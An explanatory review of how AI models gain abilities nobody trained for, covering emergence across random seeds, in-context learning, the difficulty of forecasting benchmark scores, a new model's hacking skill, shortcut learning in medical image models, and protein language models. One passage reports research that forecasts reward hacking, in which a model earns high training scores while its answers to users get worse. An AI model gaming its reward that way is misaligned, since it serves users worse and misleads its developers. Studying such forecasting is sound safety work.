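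The addition results followed this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of networks with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, as did the average score of those networks. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick one seed that gave an abrupt curve and another that gave a nearly straight one, with the same data and settings.

They then checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. An exact match fails if even one token is wrong, so they used the loss on the worst token in each answer as a smooth counterpart. The networks still fell into two groups.

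The team also ran a version of the experiment on real language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Training these from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around the level of guessing or better. All copies of the larger model already did so at 10%. The split at 10% persisted when the researchers measured loss, and a statistical test made a single cluster very unlikely (*p* < 0.001). Some groups were visible in loss but not in accuracy. The copies' overall training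 loss, by contrast, formed one smooth cluster.

These results contradict part of what each side in the dispute over emergence believes. A network either had the skill or lacked it, whichever metric the researchers used, whereas people who regard jumps as illusions expect a continuous metric to smooth them out. The size at which a jump appears can also be larger than the size the ability requires, though people who regard jumps as real tend to treat the two as the same. In the addition experiment, no network below a minimum size succeeded (three layers in one series), but some succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did. A company could therefore conclude from a failed run that its model was too small when another random seed would have worked.

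Chance may also explain some curves that fall before they rise, which the metric explanation cannot account for. On the counting task, average accuracy dropped over some ranges of network size because fewer networks succeeded. The average among successful networks did not drop.

The Qwen experiment is weaker evidence than its 80 runs might suggest. Because a random guess scores 25% on MMLU, the "successful" group had mainly learned to reply with a valid option, and only some had recovered any knowledge. Replacing the last layers of a trained model also isn't the same as training a new one. By contrast, Barez and colleagues report that van der Wal and colleagues studied full training runs and found that most abilities appeared at similar stages across seeds, although a few runs differed substantially.

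### In-context learning as a rival explanation

Another explanation is that the higher scores are real but do not each reflect a new ability. In 2024, Lu and colleagues argued that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning, which is picking up a task from examples in the prompt, combined with the model's memory of its training text and its knowledge of language. Many of the tests include worked examples in the prompt, so on this view, jumps on 50 different benchmarks may reflect the single skill of following examples. Berti and colleagues note that in-context learning itself depends on scale and becomes unreliable when the data change.

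The account is simple, but it cannot explain everything Du and colleagues found. They put worked examples in the prompts for MMLU, RACE and the trivia questions, but only performance on MMLU stayed at chance until the loss fell to 2.2. If the models had lacked only in-context learning, performance on the other two should also have stayed at chance until then.

In-context learning also appears abruptly. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, which shows how much the model gains from the extra context. This continuous measure changed sharply in the models they studied between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models formed induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict whatever followed it, so that given "A B C A B" they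 predict C.

To test whether the heads caused the change, the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads could form more easily. Single-layer networks, which otherwise never learn from context in this way, then did so, and deeper networks did so earlier. But in later controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues, many heads developed gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. So even if Lu and colleagues are right about most benchmarks, the abrupt change is in learning from context rather than in the individual tasks, and GPT-3's developers had not trained for that more general skill either.

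### Why test scores are harder to forecast than loss

Developers can forecast a large model's average loss quite well from the losses of smaller ones. Test scores have proved much harder to forecast, even on ordinary multiple-choice questions. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified where the predictability is lost. All three people who wrote the 2023 paper on metrics also worked on this one.

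They gathered results for five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how closely the models' scores tracked the amount of computation used in training. Turning a model's output into a score takes several steps. The model gives a probability to every possible continuation of the text, among them the correct option. The tester then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

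share of correct option = *p*(correct) / sum of *p* over all listed options

The option with the largest share counts as the model's answer.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the correct option's original probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy was even less closely correlated with computation. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

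Most of the difficulty in forecasting these scores comes from the wrong options. Suppose that the original probability of the correct option rises steadily across three successive models, from 10% to 20% to 30%, while that of the only wrong option goes from 5% to 25% to 15%. The correct option's share of the combined probability then goes from 67% to 44% and back to 67%, so the first and third models answer correctly and the second does not. Someone who had forecast the correct option's probability exactly would still have got the second model's score wrong.

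Switching to the Brier score barely helps, because the tester calculates it after the rescaling. A metric can therefore be smooth without being predictable, which weakens Schaeffer's 2023 suggestion that people should be able to anticipate human-level AI. Schaeffer and colleagues think forecasters might do better by also modelling how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale. Even the 90% figure only describes how scores moved across existing models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters, and is not a record of successful forecasts.

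### Forecasts of particular abilities

Some researchers have tried to forecast individual abilities instead of extrapolating from benchmark scores. Hu and colleagues came close on their emoji task by repeated sampling. In 2024, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models, giving them extra training on a task, and found that the ability appeared in less capable models than it otherwise would. They fitted a curve to how this shift depended on the amount of extra training. Barez and colleagues report that the curve, fitted only to small models, could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That is useful to a developer planning a modest increase in scale, but a new generation of models can be a much larger step. The largest GPT-3 model, for instance, has about 13 times as many parameters as the next largest.

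Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 have concentrated on bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often a model would do something rare and harmful, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis, once it had many users. A test with a few thousand queries may never trigger the behaviour. But the researchers found that the highest probabilities of a harmful response in a sample of queries grow predictably with the sample's size, which let them extrapolate from a small sample to one up to a thousand times larger. The method applies to heavier use of an existing model and does not forecast what a larger model will learn.

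Abahana and colleagues (2026) forecast reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn high scores in training while its answers get worse for users. Their predictor used signals recorded during training, such as how varied the model's outputs were. It achieved an AUC of 0.82, which means it would rank a random case of reward hacking above a random case without it 82% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

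Grokking suggests that monitoring a network's internals could give an earlier warning than test scores. But so far, nearly all the evidence is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, design a measure that detects it, and apply the measure to earlier saved copies of the same network. A forecaster would need the measure before the mechanism existed. Barez and colleagues judge that forecasting of safety-relevant abilities remains underdeveloped.

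These methods also need someone to name the ability in advance. Snell and colleagues' curve, for instance, requires training examples for the task. If a protein model were about to acquire an ability that no biologist had thought of, nobody would know which examples to collect.

### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills

A recent example comes from computer security. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software first. Mythos Preview is a general model, but its most worrying skill was in this narrow field. Anthropic said that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

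Outside evaluators agreed that the model was a step forward. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, described a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

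The choice of tests affected how large the step looked. Both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, and some observers concluded that they were equally good. Newer, harder benchmarks then revealed a wide gap. The tests of GPT-3's arithmetic had the opposite problem, because they were too coarse to show small successes at the bottom of the scale.

Most of these benchmarks measure the ability to exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding new ones was harder to establish. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in free use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily audited software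 that people had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Anthropic describes the model's hacking skill as a by-product of its skill at coding and carrying out long tasks, calling its strength in security "a direct result of that broader capability". The company reasons that a model able to understand and change complex software can also find the weaknesses in it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. If so, the skill meets half of the definition of an undesigned ability, although the evidence is the developer's own account of how it trained the model.

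It is harder to tell whether anyone expected the skill. Anthropic's announcement said that models had already shown a striking ability to find and exploit flaws over the previous year, so further improvement was no surprise. A Hacker News commenter also quoted a passage from the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, where Anthropic says that early signs in training pointed to "very strong general capabilities". General ability did improve faster than usual. Forecasting AI Futures estimated in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Someone who had known the model's general score in advance would therefore have had reason to expect better hacking too.

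People can expect an improvement without being able to forecast its size. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's ability to exploit flaws "a step-change over previous frontier models". They were most worried by its ability to turn separate weaknesses into a complete attack, which they describe as a finding of internal testing, when the model already existed.

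## Medical image models: signals that clinicians cannot see, and shortcuts

Eye doctors did not know that a photograph of the retina contains information about a patient's sex until a neural network predicted it, whereas Anthropic's testers knew what skill at hacking would look like before they measured it. Researchers have since trained networks to predict other things that specialists cannot see in medical images, including a patient's race. Some of these predictions seem to rest on real features of the body, but others rest on shortcuts, such as signs of which clinic took the X-ray. A network can score well either way, so a good score does not show which it is using.

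### Predicting sex from the retina

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network to predict risk factors for heart disease from about 1.8 million photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It estimated people's ages to within 3.3 years on average. Ophthalmologists were more surprised that it could identify a person's sex, with an AUC of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task, according to Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

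Poplin's team trained the network to predict sex, among other things, so this ability was not strictly undesigned. The surprise was that the photographs held the information at all. People cannot do this task or fully explain how the network does it, but they can easily check its answers against each patient's recorded sex.

Right answers could still come from a shortcut. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) collected ophthalmologists' many suggested explanations in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a letter to a journal. Most concerned anatomy, such as the thickness of the optic nerve head, but one was that the network had detected traces of mascara.

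One way to look for a shortcut is external validation, which means testing a model on data from a source not used in its training. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a new network with a Google service that requires no coding. They used 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study. On later Biobank photographs, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and was right 86.5% of the time. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where staff used a different model of camera, it was right only 78.6% of the time. Always answering "female" would have been right 54% of the time.

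The drop came almost entirely from diseased eyes. The network was right for 85.4% of the 144 Moorfields eyes with a healthy fovea (the small central area that gives the sharpest vision), but only 69.4% of the 108 with a diseased one. If it had relied on a quirk of the Biobank camera, it should have done badly on the healthy eyes too. With so few photographs, the 85.4% could be off by about six percentage points either way. Korot and colleagues also warn that some patients may be in both datasets, since both came from the UK and the records are anonymous.

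### What the networks pick up, and whether people can learn it

Several teams have tried to find the features that the prediction depends on. In 2020, Yamashita and colleagues measured features that eye doctors already knew about, such as the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the angles of the blood vessels. A simple statistical model using these measurements reached an AUC of 0.78 in a small group of young adults.

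Dieck and colleagues instead started by training a network on UK Biobank photographs, and it identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time. They then moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed when the square hid each part. In about 80% of the 120 photographs they examined, hiding the area around the optic disc had a strong effect on the score. They looked through hundreds of correctly classified photographs and noticed that the vessels there branch at different angles in men and women. This was one of Yamashita's features, and they found it without knowing in advance where to look.

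They also tested a genetic explanation. In most women, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random, which might leave a pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they should lack this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the researchers rejected this explanation.

Dieck's team built an online quiz to find out whether people could learn the task. Visitors were shown what to look for, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and then took a test on 50 more. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%, and the best scored around 70%. The average was only slightly better than guessing, though the difference was statistically significant. Ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else.

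Measurements have identified sex from the eye more accurately than people have by looking. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, used 42 measurements of 1,653 healthy eyes from the Japanese island of Kumejima. They report 80.4% accuracy and compare it with 97% for AI, but Poplin's 0.97 is an AUC, and their 80.4% probably is too. Their model scores each eye from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Men average 0.35 and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group. If the scores are normally distributed, that implies an AUC of about 0.81 but an accuracy of only about 74%. If 80.4% is indeed the AUC, the model gets roughly two thirds of the way from guessing (0.5) to Poplin's network (0.97), though the two studies tested different people.

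The measured differences appear to be biological. Women in these studies have more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener tint around the disc. In an earlier study of children, the measurements predicted sex correctly 56.3% of the time at an average age of 8.5 and 73.1% of the time at 11.5. A camera artefact would not explain this increase around puberty, which led Yamashita and colleagues to suspect sex hormones.

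Delavari and colleagues tested whether networks were only picking up differences in health or age. They selected photographs of men and women with diabetic eye disease so that the two sexes were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Networks trained on 2,071 of these photographs still reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. These are far below 0.97, but the small training set could explain the gap. In an earlier study, the same researchers had used 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes and reached 0.73.

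So the signal is probably real, and people have explained a good part of it. Dieck and colleagues think the network also uses features that nobody has identified yet.

### Predicting race from X-rays

Radiologists generally assumed that a patient's race is invisible on an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict it from three large collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University). The labels were patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a measure of genetic ancestry. The networks' AUCs ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on new X-rays from the collection they were trained on, and from 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from a different collection. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans, hand and neck X-rays, and mammograms.

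The team then tested possible explanations one by one. One possibility was a confounder, a factor linked to both race and the image, such as body weight. If a confounder explained the result, a model given only that factor should predict race nearly as well as a model given the image.

| Information given to the model | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
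| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.78–0.81 |
| Chest X-ray (same collection) | 0.97–0.99 |

None of the confounders predicted race nearly as well as the networks did. The researchers also tried removing them from the images. When they tested a network only on chest X-rays with no recorded disease, the AUC stayed between 0.91 and 0.95. Black patients tend to have denser bones, so the team clipped the brightest parts of the images, where bone appears. The AUC for recognising Black patients was still about 0.95.

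The researchers then degraded the images. A low-pass filter blurs an image, keeping broad shapes and removing fine texture, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks trained on high-pass images still predicted race well, even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays. Blurring hurt performance more, lowering the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72. Networks still did better than chance on images shrunk to four pixels by four. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. The signal is therefore spread through the image, and covering a single spot would not remove it.

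These tests are strong evidence that no single confounder in the table is a full explanation. The evidence on disease is less clear, because a network the team trained on MIMIC-CXR data with equal disease distribution had an AUC of 0.75. Balancing a dataset often means discarding images, which could by itself lower the score, but disease may also contribute more than the labels alone suggest. Testing confounders one by one can only rule out those that someone has thought of and recorded.

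### How a knee X-ray can "predict" beer drinking

Models can predict some facts about patients that could not plausibly show in the body. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

Knee X-rays do not show what people eat or drink, so the networks must have used something else. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, explains in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that the networks relied on confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. A network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers tried to remove one clue, the networks learned to use others, so the corrections were only marginally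 successful.

An invented example shows how well a network can score using only such a clue. Two clinics X-ray equal numbers of people. At the first, 60% of them avoid beans, and at the second, 30% do. A network that detects which clinic took the X-ray, and uses no other information about the patient, would have an AUC of 0.65, slightly higher than the real figure for beans.

The beer result is useful because it is so implausible. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a network trained on the same collection to predict knee pain, a far more plausible target. But if patients at one clinic reported more pain than patients at another, signs of which clinic a patient attended would also help predict pain, and the result would look like a medical finding.

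Race prediction differs from the beer result because the networks that Gichoya and colleagues tested kept their high scores at other hospitals, where having learned to recognise one clinic's equipment should not help. They also predicted race well when the team trained them on images from a single machine or a single hospital. But many hospitals share some habits in how they take X-rays. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, with the beam passing from front to back, while patients who can stand usually have the beam pass from back to front. If one racial group receives more bedside X-rays in most hospitals, the direction of the beam becomes a clue to race almost everywhere.

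In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) traced part of the signal to such differences in how staff take the images. Later researchers treat the x-ray view as a major contributor. This weakens an assumption in the 2022 study by Gichoya and colleagues, who argued that in two of their collections, staff imaged all patients in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

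Other studies also suggest that models may use confounders to predict race from medical images. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a model needs the structure of the image. Later work cites it as showing that a model can identify race just from the number of pixels of each shade of grey. Those counts depend on the patient's body, but also on the exposure and how the machine processes the image. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) concluded that confounders mediate the prediction. *RadDiff* (2026) introduces a system that describes in words how two sets of medical images differ. After comparing X-rays of White and Asian patients, its developers attributed race prediction "largely" to non-biological confounders.

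"Largely" is a stronger claim than Lotter's result supports. The single-machine tests do not rule out an effect of imaging practice, because images from one machine can still differ in view and settings. Even if imaging practice has an effect, patients' bodies may also contribute. It matters more to a hospital whether either kind of signal affects diagnoses.

### Does a diagnostic model use race?

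Gichoya and colleagues trained their main networks to predict race, whereas hospitals use networks trained to find disease. The fear is that a diagnostic network also recognises race and that this affects its diagnoses. To show this, researchers need evidence that the network retains information about race and that its output depends on that information. To show harm, they must also find that this dependence causes errors. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability", but acknowledged that they had not established any new differences in performance between races.

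The researchers used a common test to look for information about race in diagnostic networks. Such a network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer combines these into a diagnosis. The researchers took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The new layer succeeded, so they concluded that the features contained information about race.

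Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed why this is not enough. They applied the test to a diagnostic network, and the new last layer predicted race with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80. With a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, the AUCs were 0.77 to 0.79. That network could not have learned to look for race in X-rays, because it had never trained on any. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75.

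The test detects information that someone could extract from the features, whether or not the network's own last layer uses it. For example, a network that sorts objects by colour might have features from which a new layer could also work out their shape, even though the network doesn't use shape to sort them. A negative result would therefore rule out that the network uses the information, but a positive result does not show that it does. The same caution applies to claims that diagnostic models have learned to recognise race without being trained to. *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, an MIT article by Trafton, quotes one of the researchers calling this ability superhuman. But the diagnostic networks that Glocker and colleagues tested did hardly better than the one trained on everyday photographs.

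Glocker and colleagues also examined how often models wrongly classify patients as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned about this error in under-served groups in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). Glocker's team set their models so that 20% of all patients with some finding were wrongly classed as having none. Among Black patients, the rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR.

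They then redrew the test sets so that the racial groups were the same size and similar in age and rates of disease. The rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%, so most of the gap had come from the make-up of the test data. One gap remained in CheXpert, where the model detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of the Black patients who had it and 78% of the White patients who did. The researchers found no strong evidence that the model used race, but their method relied partly on inspecting plots and could have missed a weak effect. They also could not correct for wrong labels, which would matter if doctors had misdiagnosed one group more often.

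Yang, Zhang and Gichoya, with colleagues at MIT, found stronger signs of a link in 2024. Trafton reports that they trained many models to detect three chest conditions and compared how well each could predict patients' race, sex and age. The models that predicted these traits best also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This is a correlation across models, so some other difference between them might explain both. The researchers then retrained models using two methods, one that removed demographic information from the features and another that rewarded the model for doing better on whichever group it served worst. Both reduced the gaps. Because the second method worked without targeting demographic information, the improvement alone does not prove that race had caused the errors.

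The repairs also did not carry over reliably. When Yang and colleagues tested the corrected models on five other hospital datasets, overall accuracy stayed high, but large gaps reappeared in some models. Models with less demographic information in their features were often the fairest in new settings. This finding is the best reason in the study to take such information seriously even where nobody has shown that a model uses it.

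In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (August 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals with records of race. No model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between races within either hospital, so the models ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well in each group. But false alarm rates differed significantly between races in 107 of the models at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease, and in 54 models at the other, typically by 6 per 100.

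This happens because a model reports disease only when a patient's score is above a decision threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 out of 100, and a model gives everyone in one group ten points too many. The order of patients within that group stays the same, and so does the group's AUC. But a healthy person in the group who should have scored 45 now scores 55 and is wrongly reported as having the disease.

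A model that used race as a crude clue to disease could produce this pattern, so equal AUCs do not rule out a shortcut. Real differences between the groups in age or illness could also produce it. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when the image features came from a network with random weights, so it is unlikely that one faulty way of training the features caused it. They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Setting a different threshold for each race would require the hospital to use race openly in diagnosis. Lotter instead set a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which reduced the difference in missed disease between races.

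### Tests for shortcuts, and what they miss

External validation is good at exposing models that have learned the quirks of one hospital. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes pneumonia and COVID-19 models that had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from. But external validation misses shortcuts that hospitals share. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a set of tools for detecting shortcuts, cites models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert drains to treat the condition, so a model that recognises drains will score well in nearly every hospital but may miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testers can detect this problem by scoring the model separately on collapsed lungs without drains, but they must first suspect that it relies on drains.

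A second approach is to compare patients who match on everything except what the model predicts, as Delavari's team did, or to resample the test set, as Glocker's did. Both depend on good records. Hospitals record age, so a study can match patients by it, but not by a machine setting that nobody stored. Matching also shrinks the dataset, so a lower score afterwards may reflect having less training data.

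Researchers can also remove part of the image. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained diagnostic networks on MIMIC-CXR after cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs or blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them. They then trained a new last layer to predict race and tested the networks on CheXpert:

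| Preparation of the X-rays | AUC for race | AUC for disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Everything outside the lungs blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Cropping made race a little harder to predict and almost never harmed diagnosis. Blacking out had a larger effect on race but also harmed diagnosis, and models can use the edges of the black area as a shortcut. On X-rays from MIMIC-CXR itself, cropping did not reduce the AUC for race. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between races fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but rose slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035, on MIMIC-CXR. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can effectively reduce racial shortcut learning. Their results support a narrower claim, because the last-layer test measures how much information about race someone can extract, not how much the diagnosis depends on it.

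Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, are popular but easy to over-read. In patients with diabetic eye disease, Delavari and colleagues' maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. They suggested that the disease may progress differently in the two sexes, but noted that a map shows where a model responds, not which feature it responds to. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* points out that the network that predicted bean-eating also came with heat maps. A map is more useful as a source of ideas to test. Dieck's team used theirs to find the vessel angles, then checked that these differ between men and women.

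Another check, suggested by the knee study, is to train the same kind of network on the same images to predict something the images cannot contain. If it reaches an AUC of 0.63 for whether patients eat refried beans, then an AUC of 0.65 for a disease is no evidence of a medical discovery. A low score on the nonsense task is less informative, because the disease might be closely related to which machine took the image even if diet is not.

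A more direct test is to change how strongly a network represents the suspected shortcut. Brown and colleagues do this by training networks to predict both disease and a patient attribute such as age, and varying how much the attribute counts in training. If the gap in errors between groups grows and shrinks with the weight given to the attribute, the attribute is probably contributing to the gap. This test comes closer to showing cause and effect than the last-layer test does, but it works only for an attribute that someone has named and recorded.

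Nearly all of these tests, apart from external validation, share that limit. A randomised trial, such as the Swedish one in mammography, can show whether a system helps patients without anyone first listing the possible shortcuts, although it may not reveal which patterns the system relies on.

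## Protein and genome models: abilities nobody trained for

Biologists have an advantage over radiologists in checking a surprising model, because they can often make the molecule and measure what it does. This makes protein and DNA models a good place to look for undesigned abilities. Developers train many of these models only to fill in missing letters of a sequence, then find that the models also hold information about the shapes of proteins or the effects of mutations. Some of these findings have held up under hard tests, but some models of cells predicted no better than a simple average.

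### How filling in letters can teach a model about shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write the chain as a string of letters, called its sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape in a laboratory is slow and sequencing is cheap, so databases hold far more sequences than shapes.

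A protein language model trains on sequences alone, predicting hidden letters as a text model predicts hidden words. But the sequences also contain information about shape. Suppose that positions 20 and 90 touch when a protein folds, and that the fold holds only if one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that flips one charge ruins the protein unless the other flips too, so evolution preserves two versions, plus-minus and minus-plus. If both are equally common, a model that doesn't use position 20 to predict position 90 can give the right charge a probability of only 50%, for a loss of 0.69, while a model that links the two positions can bring the loss close to zero. Training therefore favours the link, which in effect records that the two positions touch.

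Biologists had known about such paired changes for decades and had built statistical methods to infer contacts from them. Those methods need a separate calculation for each family of related proteins, whereas a language model covers all the families in one network.

### Reading structure out of ESM

Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning*, trained models in this way on up to 250 million protein sequences, starting the ESM family. To find out what the models had learned about structure, the team fitted simple linear formulas to the networks' internal numbers. One formula predicted which of eight classes of local structure, such as a helix or a strand, occurred at each position. Another predicted which positions touch each other. The team tested both on proteins whose folds were absent from the examples used for fitting.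 They also tried the formulas on an untrained network, much as Glocker and colleagues later did with chest X-rays.

| Network | Parameters | Effective number of letters to choose from | Local structure correct | Predicted contacts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 669 million | – | 41% | 8% |
| 6 layers | 43 million | 11.8 | 62% | 19% |
| 12 layers | 85 million | 10.5 | 65% | 25% |
| 34 layers | 669 million | 8.5 | 69% | 35% |

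The third column expresses the loss as the number of letters the model is effectively choosing between, where 25 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column covers only pairs of positions at least 24 letters apart, which are the hardest to link.

Most of the information about contacts therefore came from training. An established method based on paired changes got 33% of contacts right, and ESM-1b, a tuned model about the same size as the largest one in the table, got 43%. The best specialised features of the time still did better than ESM's. When the team trained a deeper network to predict contacts, it was right 59.4% of the time with features from RaptorX, a leading structure predictor, and 56.9% with ESM-1b's. But adding features from the 34-layer model to RaptorX's raised accuracy to 63.3%, so ESM's features contained information that the older ones lacked.

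This ability meets only half of the definition of an undesigned ability. Nobody trained the models to predict structure, but Rives and colleagues had reasons to expect the models to encode it, and looked for it. The ability developed gradually, with both structure scores improving in nearly a straight line as the measure in the third column fell during training.

In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model* (2023), Lin, Akin and colleagues extended the work to ESM-2, a family of models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. They fitted a read-out that gave coordinates for every atom and tested it on proteins not used in the fitting. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means roughly the right fold, the largest model averaged 0.72 on one test set and 0.55 on a harder one.

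Average accuracy improved with model size, but predictions for some proteins improved abruptly. The researchers picked out two examples, 7QQA and T1056. For each, the table gives the error in the predicted shape in ångströms (an atom is one to a few ångströms across). It also gives the model's perplexity on the protein's sequence, which is the effective number of letters the model is choosing between.

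| Parameters | 7QQA error | 7QQA perplexity | T1056 error | T1056 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 7.7 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| 35 million | 7.0 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| 150 million | 3.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| 650 million | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| 3 billion | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 15 billion | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Distance is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create these jumps. In both cases, perplexity on that protein dropped sharply at the same step. Across the models, average perplexity and average accuracy had a correlation of about −0.99, although a strong correlation is unsurprising when a few models all improve together. Someone could have forecast the average for the 15-billion-parameter model fairly well without knowing that T1056 would jump.

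Lin and colleagues then built ESMFold, which adds a larger structure predictor to ESM-2. In two weeks, they used it to predict the shapes of more than 617 million proteins, mostly from microbes. ESMFold gave more than 225 million of these predictions a high confidence score. No laboratory could check that many structures, so users have to rely on the score.

### Confident shapes for proteins that may not fold

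DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 gives a similar score, called pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how accurate each part of a predicted structure is. Unlike ESM, AlphaFold 2 was trained directly on known structures, so predicting structure is its intended task. Many proteins contain disordered stretches with no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 2 tends to give these low scores. Biologists now commonly use a low score as a sign of disorder, although DeepMind didn't train the score to detect it.

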